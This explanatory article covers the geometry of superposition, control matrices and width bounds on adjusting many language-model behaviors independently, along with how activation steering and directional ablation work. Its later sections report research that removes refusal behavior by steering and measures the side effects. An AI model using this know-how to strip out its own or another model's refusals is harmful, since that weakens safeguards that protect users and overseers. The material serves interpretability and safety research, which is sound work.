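# Limits on adjusting many behaviors independently in a neural network with superposition

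## What it means to adjust one behavior without changing others

A neural network is a program whose output depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, which an automatic training process has tuned on examples. The language models behind chatbots are neural networks with billions of weights. After training, developers often want to change one of a model's behaviors, meaning a measurable property of its output. For example, they may want the model to refuse requests for help with weapons, stop repeating an outdated fact, or write shorter answers. They usually want all its other behaviors to stay the same.

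Adjusting one behavior of a neural network often changes others. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (Springer, Lee and colleagues, 2026) notes that further training on mathematics problems can weaken a model's refusals of harmful requests, even though nothing in the problems is harmful. Such an unwanted change is a side effect. Some side effects have ordinary causes, such as badly chosen training examples, but others may be unavoidable. A network represents far more properties than any of its layers has dimensions, so its behaviors have to share those dimensions, and it may be impossible to adjust one without disturbing others. How far that is true depends partly on geometry.

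### Layers, activations and features

A network computes in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before, multiplies them by its weights, adds up the results, usually applies a simple nonlinear function, and passes on a new list. That list is the activation vector, and its length is the layer's width, d. Language models handle text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and compute an activation vector for each token at each layer. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) describes this vector as a running sum of the token's initial vector and the output of every block up to that point. In the three models that the paper studies, the vector has several thousand entries.

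Weights stay the same from one input to the next, while activations differ with every input. A developer can leave the weights unchanged and add a vector to the activations while the model runs, which researchers call steering. A developer can also change the weights, either by further training or by a direct edit.

A list of d numbers is also an arrow in a d-dimensional space, and researchers usually model a feature (a property of the input or of the computation that the network represents) as a direction in that space. The evidence that features are directions is good but incomplete. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) lists many features that fit this model, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. Turning that feature up made Claude write about the bridge. The survey also lists features that don't fit, such as the days of the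 week, which some language models arrange in a circle, and the numbers in an addition problem, which some arrange along a spiral. Whether a feature fits can also depend on how the researcher describes it. In a network trained on the board game Othello, a linear readout of "black" versus "white" pieces was right only 62–75% of the time, while a linear readout of "mine" versus "yours" reached 99%. Any limit derived by assuming that features are directions therefore holds only to the extent that the assumption is accurate.

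### Superposition

In d dimensions, at most d directions can all be perpendicular to one another. A network that gave every feature its own perpendicular direction could therefore represent at most d features, and moving the activations along one direction would leave the other features unchanged. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that small networks can represent well over d features.

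Their networks are trained to compress a list of feature values into fewer dimensions and then recover the list. The compression step assigns each feature a direction, multiplies each direction by its feature's value, and adds the results. The recovery step measures the resulting vector along each feature's direction, adds a constant, and applies a ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. The researchers then varied how often the features were active, meaning nonzero.

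When the network had five dimensions for 20 features that were always active, it represented the five most important features and dropped the other fifteen. A version without the ReLU did this no matter how rare the features were. As the features became rarer, the version with the ReLU began to store extra ones along overlapping directions, at first in opposed pairs, where one feature's direction is the exact reverse of another's, and then in other shapes. For example, five equally important, rarely active features in two dimensions form a regular pentagon. Representing more features than there are dimensions by letting their directions overlap is called superposition. The overlap causes interference, which means that a readout of one feature also picks up part of any other active feature whose direction overlaps with it.

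Storing two features in the same dimension can cause fewer errors than leaving one of them out. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, with two features and one dimension. Each feature is on with probability p and off otherwise. The network could give the dimension to one feature and always guess "off" for the other, which is wrong with probability p. Or it could store the features as +1 and −1, which works perfectly unless both are on. In that case they cancel and the network reads both as off, so it makes two errors with probability p², or 2p² errors on average. Sharing is better whenever p is below one half. At p = 0.05, it makes a tenth as many errors (0.005 against 0.05 on average). Most features of text, such as the mention of a bridge, are rarer than that.

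All of these results come from very small networks trained on artificial data, and Elhage and colleagues said they did not know how much carries over to larger ones. Nobody has the full list of features in a large trained network, so researchers have to estimate the directions, and the estimates can be wrong.

### Write vectors, read vectors and the control matrix

Interference between stored features causes side effects when someone tries to control them. Suppose a developer adjusts behavior j by adding a vector uⱼ, called the write vector for behavior j, to the activations. If uⱼ is small, the change in behavior i depends only on how far the activations move along one direction, the read vector rᵢ. The effect of adjustment j on behavior i is then the inner product rᵢ · uⱼ, which is the sum of the products of the two vectors' matching entries. The effect is zero when the vectors are perpendicular.

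The control matrix has a row for each behavior that might change and a column for each behavior the developer adjusts. Its entry (i, j) is the effect on behavior i of adjusting behavior j by one unit. If control is perfectly independent, the control matrix is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros everywhere else.

The zeros in the control matrix require each feature's write vector to be perpendicular to the *other* features' read vectors, but the write vectors don't have to be perpendicular to each other. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) point this out in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, which uses the same pair of vectors to study storage. For example, the write vectors (1, 0) and (1, 1) are 45 degrees apart, but with the read vectors (1, −1) and (0, 1), the control matrix is still the identity.

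Perpendicular write vectors don't guarantee that behaviors will change independently either. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) describes steering vectors for five traits, including autonomy, persistence and deference. The largest cosine between any two of the vectors was 0.086, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means the same direction. The behaviors still changed together, apparently along a single axis of "agency."

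Read vectors are hard to find. *What Is the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) defines the direction for a capability as the gradient of its score, meaning the rates at which the score changes as each activation changes. This gradient can differ from one input to the next, so a control matrix describes small pushes on one input, or an average over many. Another common method is to fit a probe, a direction along which an observer can detect a concept. However, the best direction for detecting a concept may not be the best one for changing it. Sadeghi and Becker compared directions at an equal side effect, measured as the shift in the model's predictions on neutral sentences. For truthfulness and sentiment, the two directions differed in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept.

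### Three behaviors in a plane

The simplest crowded case has three behaviors and two dimensions. Shi and colleagues analyze it, and Elhage and colleagues had already seen trained networks settle into it. Draw three arrows of length 1 from a common center, 120 degrees apart, and let each arrow be both the write vector and the read vector of one behavior. The inner product of any two different arrows is −1/2, which gives this control matrix:

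| | Adjust behavior 1 | Adjust behavior 2 | Adjust behavior 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on behavior 1 | 1 | −1/2 | −1/2 |
| Effect on behavior 2 | −1/2 | 1 | −1/2 |
| Effect on behavior 3 | −1/2 | −1/2 | 1 |

In this example of three behaviors in two dimensions, raising behavior 1 by one unit lowers each of the others by half a unit. A ReLU after the readout removes this side effect only if the other two start at zero, in which case it turns their −1/2 into 0. If behavior 2 is already at 1 when the developer raises behavior 1, both end up at 1/2. If all three go up by the same amount, the arrows cancel, the activation vector is zero, and the outcome is the same as making no adjustment.

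No write vector can raise one behavior without changing another, if the changes are measured before the ReLU. The three read vectors add up to zero, so the changes in the three behaviors also add up to zero, whereas raising one behavior alone by one unit would require a total of 1. The developer can only choose how the unwanted changes are split between the other two behaviors. For example, one write vector raises behavior 1 by one unit and leaves behavior 2 unchanged, but lowers behavior 3 by one unit.

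No push in this plane can raise all three together. This limitation matters little when features are rare, and Elhage and colleagues argue that when features are equally important and equally sparse, the best pattern to leave unrepresented is the one where they all rise together. The network's solution therefore works well for the inputs it usually gets, but it leaves out the combination a developer would need to raise all three behaviors at once.

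### The exact limit

The same reasoning works for any width d. The control matrix is the product of two matrices, one with the n read vectors as its rows and the other with the n write vectors as its columns. The adjustments affect the n behaviors only through the layer's d numbers, so this product has rank at most d, where rank is the number of independent patterns of change that a matrix can produce. Perfect independent control requires the control matrix to be the identity matrix, which has rank n. Fixed linear adjustments in a layer of width d can therefore set at most d behaviors exactly and independently.

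To move behavior 1 alone, the write vector has to be perpendicular to the read vector of every other behavior. Each of these conditions removes one dimension from the set of possible write vectors, unless it follows from earlier ones. In a d-dimensional space, d − 1 independent conditions leave a single line, and one more leaves only the zero vector, which changes nothing. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the same obstacle with three independent switches, each of which flips the sign of one coordinate in three-dimensional space. The switches have to interfere when they are drawn in a plane.

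This theorem applies only to adjustments that add the same vector every time, in one layer, with effects proportional to the vector's size. It allows no error. A nonlinear step such as the ReLU can hide some violations, as in the triangle example.

*On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation* (2026) reports tests with up to four steering vectors at once. As the number grew, both the intended traits and the coherence of the text got worse. Lack of room may still have contributed, even though four is far below several thousand. The n in the theorem counts the behaviors that should stay the same as well as the ones that should change, and coherent writing alone depends on a great many that should stay the same.

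### Changing weights instead of activations

A steering vector is the same for every input, but the vector that a weight change adds to the activations depends on the input, because the change alters how a layer transforms its input. Changing the weights also gives a developer many more numbers to adjust. A single weight matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has almost 17 million entries, and a whole model has billions.

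Each behavior i has a gradient with respect to the weights, gᵢ, which lists how fast the behavior changes as each weight changes. If a developer changes the weights by a small amount Δθ, the effect on behavior i is, to first order, the inner product gᵢ · Δθ. The gradients serve as read vectors and the weight changes as write vectors. The rank of this control matrix can be as high as the number of weights the developer may change, so even a few million behaviors can still be below that limit.

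Even with enough dimensions, adjusting one behavior independently of another can require a large change. If two behaviors have gradients only 10 degrees apart, a change that moves the first and leaves the second alone has to be almost six times as long as the shortest change that would move the first by the same amount, ignoring the second. Long changes are a problem because the formula is accurate only for small ones. It holds to first order, which means it approximates the network's response as a straight line, and over a larger distance the response bends.

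Harmless training can damage a model's refusals, even though a random change to a billion weights would put, on average, only a millionth of its squared length into any fixed set of 1,000 safety-relevant dimensions. Springer and colleagues explain that training can start out perpendicular to the sensitive directions and then curve into them. Under certain conditions, they prove that the damage grows early on with the fourth power of training time, so doubling the training would multiply it by sixteen. One condition is that the new task's curvature points toward the sensitive directions, so the number of dimensions alone doesn't determine whether training will damage refusals.

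### Exact or approximate, one or many

Developers rarely need side effects to be exactly zero. They can set a tolerance, ε, for the largest side effect they will accept. This considerably increases the number of behaviors they can adjust independently, because a layer has room for far more nearly perpendicular directions than exactly perpendicular ones. Garg and colleagues prove that the number of features a layer can hold in readable form may grow exponentially with its width, provided that few are active at once.

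Whether a given control matrix counts as good control depends on k, the number of behaviors that the developer adjusts together. Suppose every unwanted entry in the matrix has size 0.02, so that each adjustment shifts every other behavior by that amount, and the tolerance is 0.1. One adjustment at a time is safe, but five at once can use up the whole tolerance on some behavior if their side effects all point the same way. If the signs are random, the side effects partly cancel and their total typically grows with the square root of the number of adjustments, so it takes about 25 to reach the same level.

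Real steering vectors can overlap far more than 0.02. *ORBIT* (2026) reports a cosine of −0.45 between the vectors for concise and expert tones, and 0.46 between those for casual and empathetic tones. Adding the first two vectors together partly cancels their effects, while adding the other two shifts the model further in each direction than intended.

Null-space projection is a common way to protect other behaviors. It restricts a change to directions that, to first order, leave a chosen set of behaviors unchanged. Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) use it in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* to preserve a model's general abilities during safety training. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) projects gradients under a first-order constraint for the same purpose.

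### Where side effects come from

A side effect can come from packing overlap, from intrinsic overlap or from the update procedure, and each calls for a different remedy.

Packing overlap is overlap between unrelated behaviors that exists only because the network has too few dimensions to give them perpendicular directions. The −1/2 entries in the triangle are entirely packing overlap. With a third dimension, the three arrows could be perpendicular to each other, and those entries would be zero. In general, a wider layer should reduce this kind of side effect.

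Intrinsic overlap remains at any width because the behaviors share causes or need the same computation. Refusing to explain how to poison somebody and answering a nurse's question about an overdose both depend on recognizing that the subject is poison, so extra width can't separate them completely. Young defines it as the overlap that would remain between two features in the best possible representation as width grows without limit, and derives a formula that splits the unwanted effects of safety training into an intrinsic part and a part due to packing. The shared "agency" axis could well be intrinsic overlap, since the five write vectors hardly overlapped, but a measurement at a single width can't rule out packing later in the network.

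The update procedure can cause damage that neither the network's limited capacity nor the behaviors themselves make unavoidable. Null-space projection, for example, guarantees that a change won't affect the protected directions if the developer knows them exactly. In practice, the developer estimates them from a finite sample, so part of every change leaks into the protected directions. *FedAlphaEdit* (2026) cites work showing that these leaks accumulate over a sequence of edits.

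*Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest example. The researchers rewrote 10,000 facts in a language model with eight billion weights. Two standard methods that made the edits in sequence had failed by about 2,000 edits, and the model lost general language ability as well as the new facts. When the researchers solved for all the edits jointly, the model still worked after 10,000. They then derived a rule that edits one fact at a time and, apart from rounding errors, produces the same weights as the joint solution. The model therefore had room for all the new facts, and the older sequential rules caused the damage.

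## How many behaviors one layer lets you adjust

A layer of width d can adjust at most d behaviors exactly. Developers who accept small side effects can adjust more, and a theorem that Garg and colleagues proved in February 2026 helps estimate how many more. For a layer that represents n features, with at most k active on any one input, the theorem gives the width that lets a single linear map read every feature with an error below ε.

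### From reading features to adjusting behaviors

Each feature j has a value zⱼ between −1 and 1, and most of these values are zero. The activation vector is the sum of the write vectors uⱼ, each multiplied by its zⱼ. Reading it along rᵢ gives the signal, zᵢ(rᵢ · uᵢ), plus an interference term zⱼ(rᵢ · uⱼ) for every other active feature j. The full list of readings is Cz, where C is the matrix with entries rᵢ · uⱼ. Garg and colleagues require every entry of Cz − z to be smaller than ε in absolute value, for every list z with at most k nonzero entries.

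C is also the control matrix. Suppose a developer wants to change each behavior j by zⱼ, where the vector z has at most k nonzero entries, and adds all the vectors zⱼuⱼ to the activations. If the behaviors respond linearly, they change by Cz, and the same inequality means that each behavior's change is within ε of the intended change. This interpretation is an inference from the mathematics. Garg and colleagues write about storing and reading features and make no claim about side effects.

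The storage problem allows a free choice of both write vectors and read vectors. Control is harder in this respect, because training has already fixed the read vectors and a developer adjusting the model can choose only the write vectors. A proof that a layer is too narrow for any choice of vectors therefore also applies to control, but a proof that some choice works applies only if the network's read vectors are spread out well enough.

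The theorem also assumes a definite list of features, each with a fixed direction. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) looked for evidence of such features in two models that turn text into vectors. They trained sparse autoencoders, which learn a list of feature directions from a model's activations, and compared lists of different lengths. About 70% of the features in lists of roughly 4,000 had a match in every longer list, up to 131,072 features. This supports the assumption for many features, but not all.

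### Random directions are nearly perpendicular

Garg and colleagues use random vectors to show that a moderate width is enough. They give each behavior a vector whose d entries are each +1/√d or −1/√d with equal probability, and they use it as both the write vector and the read vector. Every vector has length 1, so each adjustment has exactly the intended effect on its own behavior.

The side effect of adjustment j on behavior i is then the inner product of two random vectors, which is an average of d random signs. When d is large, this average is usually close to zero. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages of independent random numbers, implies that the average exceeds μ in size with probability at most 2e^(−dμ²/2). There are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of behaviors, so the probability that any pair overlaps by more than μ is less than n²e^(−dμ²/2). This bound equals 1 when d = 4 ln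 n / μ², so at that width the probability is below 1 and at least one choice of vectors keeps every overlap within μ.

If the developer makes k adjustments, each behavior receives at most k side effects. In the worst case they all push it the same way. Setting μ = ε/k keeps their sum within ε even then, and the width becomes

d = 4k² ln n / ε².

The required width grows with the logarithm of the number of behaviors, so a modest increase in width makes room for many more of them. With one adjustment at a time and a tolerance of 0.1, a layer of width 4,096 has room for about 28,000 behaviors. Doubling the width squares that number, to about 780 million.

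With n = 10,000 behaviors and the same tolerance of 0.1, the formula gives a width of about 3,700 for one adjustment at a time, so a layer of width 4,096 is wide enough. Random 4,096-dimensional vectors would meet the tolerance on every pair with a probability of at least 87%.

When the developer makes k adjustments together, the required width grows with k². By this method, two adjustments need a width of about 14,700, and ten need about 370,000. Those widths are larger than necessary, because a layer of width 10,000 could give each of the 10,000 behaviors its own perpendicular direction and have no side effects. Random directions need less width than perpendicular ones only when there are far more behaviors. For ten adjustments among a billion behaviors, the formula gives a width of about 830,000, while perpendicular directions would need a width of a billion.

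### Write vectors may overlap each other

The construction shows that width of order k² log n is enough, but leaves open whether a smaller width would also work. The fact that too many vectors in a small space must overlap rules out a smaller width only if each behavior has the same write and read vector. The two can differ, as in the earlier example with write vectors 45 degrees apart.

Garg and colleagues give a more extreme example. It starts with nearly perpendicular unit vectors c₁, …, cₙ and adds two more, a and b, which are nearly perpendicular to all of those and to each other. The write vectors are uᵢ = cᵢ + 3a and the read vectors are rᵢ = cᵢ + 3b. Any two write vectors have a cosine of about 0.9 because they share the component 3a, and any two read vectors do too because they share 3b. But the read vectors are nearly perpendicular to a, so rᵢ · uⱼ is still close to 0 for two different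 behaviors and close to 1 for a behavior and its own adjustment.

This arrangement magnifies the small leftover overlaps by a factor of up to 16, so the guarantee needs a layer 256 times as wide. Each write vector is also about three times as long, which makes the linear approximation less reliable. Garg and colleagues prove that if all the vectors must have a length close to 1 and the errors must be very small, each write vector has to line up with its own read vector, and different behaviors need nearly perpendicular directions. A high cosine between two steering vectors is therefore a good reason to check for side effects, but it doesn't prove that there are any.

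### Why the worst case grows with k²

The lower bound has to hold for every choice of write and read vectors, so its proof works directly with the entries of the control matrix. Suppose some set of vectors meets the tolerance for every combination of k adjustments. Then each behavior responds by more than ε/k, in either direction, to fewer than 2k of the other adjustments. If it responded that strongly to 2k of them, at least k of the responses would have the same sign, and making those k adjustments together would shift the behavior by more than ε.

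The rest of the proof shows that a layer that is too narrow always contains such a behavior. It starts from Noga Alon's theorem that a matrix close to the identity must have high rank. If an r × r matrix has ones on the diagonal and all its other entries are smaller than μ, its rank is at least of order log r / (μ² log(1/μ)), for μ between 1/√r and 1/2. The control matrix for any r behaviors has rank at most d. So if d is smaller than Alon's bound with μ set to about ε/k, every group of r behaviors includes two where adjusting one moves the other by more than ε/k.

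Suppose we draw a point for each behavior and a line between the members of every such pair. Any r points then have at least one line among them. Turán's theorem, a result about graphs, gives the smallest number of lines such a drawing can have, about n²/(2r). Garg and colleagues choose r = n/(4k + 1). There are then enough lines that some behavior must respond by more than ε/k to at least 2k adjustments, which contradicts the guarantee.

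For a fixed tolerance, the width must therefore be at least of order (k²/log k) log(n/k). The construction with random vectors needs a width of order k² log n, so the two results nearly match. In the worst case, the required width grows roughly quadratically with k under any arrangement.

The lower bound applies only when ε is larger than √5 · k^(3/2)/√n. For ten adjustments and a tolerance of 0.1, this requires more than 500,000 behaviors, so the theorem doesn't apply to the example with 10,000. The theorem also leaves a constant unspecified, so it gives a rate of growth but not a specific width.

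### The smallest possible side effects

A simpler inequality does give numbers for the example. It is a version of the Welch bound, which limits how far apart n vectors of length 1 can be in d dimensions. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) proves it for separate write and read vectors.

Scale the adjustments so that each changes its own behavior by exactly one unit. The diagonal entries of the control matrix then add up to n. For any matrix of rank at most d, the square of that sum is at most d times the sum of the squares of all the entries. The squares of all the entries must therefore add up to at least n²/d. The ones on the diagonal account for n of this, which leaves at least n(n − d)/d for the side effects. Dividing by the n(n − 1) entries off the diagonal shows that their average square is at least

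(n − d) / (d(n − 1)).

The largest side effect can't be smaller than the square root of this number. For three behaviors in a plane, it is 1/2, so the triangle from the previous section has the smallest possible side effects. For 10,000 behaviors in a layer of width 4,096, it is about 0.012. The bound is relative to the intended effect, so halving every adjustment halves the intended change along with the side effects.

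A side effect of 0.012 is well within the tolerance of 0.1 for one adjustment, but it is too large for ten. If the ten largest side effects on a behavior must add up to less than 0.1, the root-mean-square side effect on that behavior must be below 0.01. At width 4,096, the root-mean-square over the whole matrix is at least 0.012, so no choice of write and read vectors can keep all 10,000 behaviors within 0.1 for every combination of ten adjustments.

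Combining Borobia and colleagues' inequality with Garg and colleagues' worst-case condition gives a minimum width for any k. Neither paper includes this calculation. The table also allows for a small error in each adjustment's effect on its own behavior, which lowers the minimum slightly.

| Adjustments at once (10,000 behaviors, tolerance 0.1) | Width that is enough | Width below which no arrangement works |
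|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,700 | 80 |
| 2 | 10,000 | 350 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 4,950 |

The true requirement for ten adjustments therefore lies somewhere between 4,950 and 10,000.

The same paper also covers the case where the read vectors are already fixed, which is closer to a developer's situation. Each behavior then has one best write vector, which changes the behavior by one unit with the smallest total of squared side effects. That total is 1/h − 1, where h is the behavior's leverage. Leverage ranges from 0 to 1 and measures how distinct the behavior's read vector is from the others. The leverages add up to d, so their average is d/n. In the example, the average is 0.41, and a behavior with that leverage has a total of 1.44. A behavior with a leverage of 0.1 has a total of 9, about six times as much. The sum of these totals across all behaviors is smallest when every behavior has the same leverage.

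Borobia and colleagues applied this measure to 40 published sets of directions from language models, most of them learned by sparse autoencoders, in layers with widths from 576 to 4,096. In all 40, the average squared interference was above the theoretical minimum by 0.6% to 20%, even with the best possible readout. Random vectors came within 0.05% of the minimum. For one model, they also compared autoencoders trained in the same way on the real model and on a copy with random weights. Directions from the random copy came much closer to the minimum, so the excess in the real model reflects something it learned.

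An excess of at most 20% suggests that, on average, real feature directions use the available room almost as well as random ones do. But the average can hide serious conflicts between particular behaviors. Borobia and colleagues describe a set of vectors that reaches the minimum exactly even though it consists of several copies of the same perpendicular directions. Two behaviors with identical read vectors always move together, however low the average is. Feature directions from an autoencoder are also only a stand-in for the read vectors of behaviors, which nobody has measured on this scale.

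### Typical side effects are much smaller than the worst ones

A worst-case guarantee covers every combination of k adjustments, including the one with the worst side effects. There are about 10³³ ways to choose ten behaviors out of 10,000, and a developer will try very few of them. In an ordinary combination, the side effects partly cancel each other out.

With random vectors at width 4,096, a single side effect is typically about 1/√4,096, or 0.016. Ten adjustments typically have a total side effect on another behavior of √10 times that, about 0.05, which is half the tolerance of 0.1. Out of 10,000 behaviors, about 430 (4%) would shift by more than 0.1, and the largest shift would be about 0.2. Someone could deliberately shift one behavior by about 0.55 by picking the ten adjustments that overlap most with its read vector and choosing their signs so that they all push the same way.

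Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, proves a guarantee for the ordinary case. Fix any set of k features, and then draw the directions at random. If there is no other noise, a width of

d = 2k ln(2n/δ) / ε²

keeps all n errors below ε with a probability of at least 1 − δ. This width grows in proportion to k, where the worst-case guarantee needs k². In simulations with up to 24 active features, Vompa found that a bell-curve approximation, the same kind that gives the figures of 0.05 and 0.2 above, predicted the rate of failures well when failures were rare.

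For ten adjustments at width 4,096, the formula gives a 99% probability that every side effect stays below about 0.27. Keeping them all below 0.1 with the same probability would require a width of about 29,000, which is again more than the 10,000 needed for perpendicular directions. So even in the ordinary case, this layer can't be expected to keep the side effects on all 10,000 behaviors within 0.1 during ten adjustments, though it can do so for about 96% of them.

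The ordinary case also assumes that the choice of adjustments is unrelated to how the directions overlap, which may not hold in practice. A developer who wants a model to be more formal, more cautious and more polite is choosing related behaviors. The write vectors for these behaviors may well all push some other behavior, which the developer didn't mean to change, in the same direction. The side effects then add up as they do in the worst case.

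### Computing a new vector for each combination

So far, we have assumed that the developer prepares one write vector for each behavior in advance and adds up the ones needed. The developer could instead compute a new vector for each combination of behaviors. A classic result in compressed sensing, the study of how to recover a long list of mostly zero values from a few measurements, suggests that this takes far fewer dimensions.

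The result was originally about reading feature values. Suppose an observer knows all the write vectors but sees only their weighted sum, which many different lists of feature values could have produced. The observer picks the list whose absolute values have the smallest total, a method called ℓ1 minimization. *Decoding by Linear Programming* (Candes and Tao, 2004) proves that this recovers the true list exactly if the list has few enough nonzero values and the vectors satisfy a condition called restricted isometry, which roughly means that any small group of them behaves almost as if perpendicular. Random vectors satisfy it with very high probability at a width of order k log(n/k), where k is the number of nonzero values and n is the total number of features. For ten features out of 10,000, k ln(n/k) is only about 69, and the width needed is a constant times that.

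One step in the proof can serve as a method for adjusting behaviors. For any k behaviors and any intended changes to them, Candes and Tao construct a single vector that produces exactly those changes. The vector is a weighted sum of the k read vectors, with weights found by solving k equations in k unknowns. These weights account for the overlaps among the k behaviors, which a sum of ready-made write vectors can't do. The vector also has little effect on the other behaviors, apart from a limited number of exceptions. If the proof allows k exceptions, the width it needs for a fixed tolerance grows in proportion to k, up to a logarithmic factor.

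The comparison suggests that the k² scaling is specific to adding up fixed write vectors and requiring a guarantee for every behavior left unadjusted. This too is an inference, since Candes and Tao studied data recovery. In the example with random vectors, solving the ten equations removes the errors on the ten adjusted behaviors, but the others still shift by about 0.05 each.

A developer can also use null-space projection to hold some of the other behaviors at zero change, up to the rank limit. The vector must then be longer to make the same changes, and a longer vector disturbs the unprotected behaviors more. With random read vectors in the example, protecting 2,048 behaviors raises the typical side effect on the remaining ones from 0.05 to 0.07, and protecting about 3,700 raises it to 0.16. Protection therefore works best for a short list of the most important behaviors.

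### What a nonlinear layer could do

Later layers are nonlinear, so they might remove interference that a linear readout would pass on. How much they can remove depends on the nonlinearity. For features that are either on or off, Garg and colleagues prove that adding a constant to the linear readout and then applying a ReLU, or any other function that never decreases, doesn't help much in the worst case. The required width still grows at least as fast as (k²/log k) log(n/k).

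*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) studies when the same kind of readout, with each feature's read vector equal to its write vector, identifies exactly which features are on. In a layer of width d with n features, the readout succeeds on every combination of up to about √d features if the vectors are spread as well as possible. When features switch on at random, it succeeds on almost all combinations of up to about d/log n features. At a width of 4,096 with 10,000 features, √d is 64 and d/ln n is 445, ignoring constant factors. As with linear readouts, the limit is much lower when the guarantee has to cover every combination rather than just the ordinary ones.

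A threshold of this kind would help with behaviors that are either on or off. If a behavior stays off until its input passes 0.5, a side effect of 0.2 alone does not turn it on. The threshold would not help with a behavior that varies by degree, such as the length of an answer, or with one that is already close to its threshold.

A more elaborate nonlinear computation could in principle work out from the sum which adjustments the developer made, as ℓ1 minimization does. Vompa cites a proof that transformers, the type of network behind current language models, can carry out step-by-step decoding methods of this sort. But training has already determined what the later layers compute, so a developer can't count on them to decode a vector added from outside. Such a decoder would also have to deal with the features activated by the text itself, which count toward k along with the adjustments.

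Some conflicts can't be resolved by any decoder. Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate this by using the triangle's three vectors to represent red, green and blue. A dark red, with one third of full red and no green or blue, gives the same vector as a salmon pink with full red and two thirds each of green and blue. If these were two sets of adjustments, the later layers would receive identical activations and produce identical results.

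### Adjusting everything at once

All of these savings depend on k being small. At the other extreme, a developer might want to change all n behaviors at once by independent amounts. Shi and colleagues give the smallest error any linear scheme can achieve in this case. If each intended change has a variance of 1, the total squared error is at least n − d on average. The rank limit leaves at least n − d patterns of change out of reach, and each adds 1 to the average error.

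For 10,000 behaviors and a width of 4,096, the minimum error is 5,904. The developer misses at least 59% of the intended variance, however well the write and read vectors fit together. A scheme that reaches this minimum changes each behavior by only 41% of the intended amount on average. This shortfall accounts for part of the error, and side effects account for the rest.

Requiring every change to be full size increases the total error. By the Welch bound, the total squared side effects are then at least n(n − d)/d, or about 14,400. Leaving the model unchanged would give a total squared error of 10,000, so by this measure, adjusting all 10,000 behaviors at full strength is worse than adjusting none.

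The calculation assumes that the intended changes are unrelated. The layer can do better if the changes follow a smaller number of patterns, for instance because the developer always wants certain behaviors to rise and fall together. It can produce all of the changes exactly if there are at most 4,096 such patterns and its read vectors allow them.

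## What happens to other behaviors when models are steered

The width bounds give the smallest side effects possible with well-chosen write vectors. Researchers who steer real language models have to estimate these vectors from examples, and they often measure large side effects. Most of these effects seem to come from related behaviors or from how researchers find and apply the vectors, and only some seem to come from the network having too few dimensions.

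### How steering works

To steer a model, a developer collects two sets of prompts that differ in the behavior of interest. For refusal, one set could be harmful requests, which the model refuses, and the other ordinary instructions, which it follows. The developer runs both sets through the model and records the activation vector at one layer, usually at the last token of each prompt. The steering vector is the difference between the two sets' average activation vectors. It includes every difference between the sets, so if the harmful requests also happen to be shorter, the vector partly encodes length.

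The developer then chooses a layer and a strength, typically by trying many combinations on a separate set of prompts. While the model runs, a program multiplies the vector by the strength and adds the result to the activations at that layer. The later layers then compute from the changed activations.

A common variant, directional ablation, removes a behavior by subtracting the part of the activation that lies along the steering vector. If u is the steering vector scaled to length 1, the activation x becomes x − (x · u)u. The size of this change depends on the input, and an activation with no component along u does not change.

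### Side effects across safety behaviors

*SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest measurement of side effects. It applied five steering methods to three models (Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B) to remove refusals, reduce hallucinations (false or unsupported statements) or reduce social bias. After each change, it tested the model on 18 datasets covering the steered behaviors, reasoning, truthfulness, moral and political judgment, and social behaviors such as sycophancy (uncritical agreement with the user) and attempts to prolong a conversation.

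Siu and colleagues tested removing refusals, which is what an attacker would want. They did not test adding the refusal vector because doing so is known to make models refuse everything, which is a severe side effect.

They summarize the side effects of each change in one number, which they call entanglement. If y is the model's score on a dataset before steering, y′ its score afterwards, and m the number of datasets outside the steered behavior, then

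entanglement = √( (1/m) Σ (y′ − y)² ).

This is the root-mean-square change in the other scores. It roughly corresponds to the typical size of the off-diagonal entries in one column of the control matrix.

Squaring hides whether a change was good or bad, so Siu and colleagues also separated harmful changes from beneficial ones. Of 990 changes in behaviors they had not meant to steer, 515 were harmful, 343 were beneficial and 132 were zero. The harmful changes made up 84.3% of the squared total, so a typical harmful change was roughly twice as large as a typical beneficial one. Random interference could produce the same imbalance, because training has already tuned these behaviors and an arbitrary disturbance is more likely to worsen them than improve them.

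The distribution of the side effects is more informative. The table gives the entanglement in percentage points, averaged over models and methods. It leaves out political views because they have no better or worse direction.

| Behavior measured | Removing refusals | Reducing hallucinations | Reducing bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | – | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Hallucination | 3.2 | – | 2.2 |
| Bias | 2.8 | 2.9 | – |
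| Social behaviors | 12.9 | 4.2 | 3.7 |
| Reasoning | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
| Truthfulness | 6.6 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Moral judgment | 9.7 | 6.9 | 3.4 |

Random interference should spread fairly evenly over unrelated behaviors, but the effects of removing refusals on social behaviors and moral judgment account for 58% of the sum of squared effects, while reasoning hardly changed. Some of this contrast may come from the test formats, since the reasoning tests are multiple-choice and the social tests use free text scored by another model. But scores on the same social tests changed three times as much when the researchers removed refusals as when they reduced hallucinations or bias.

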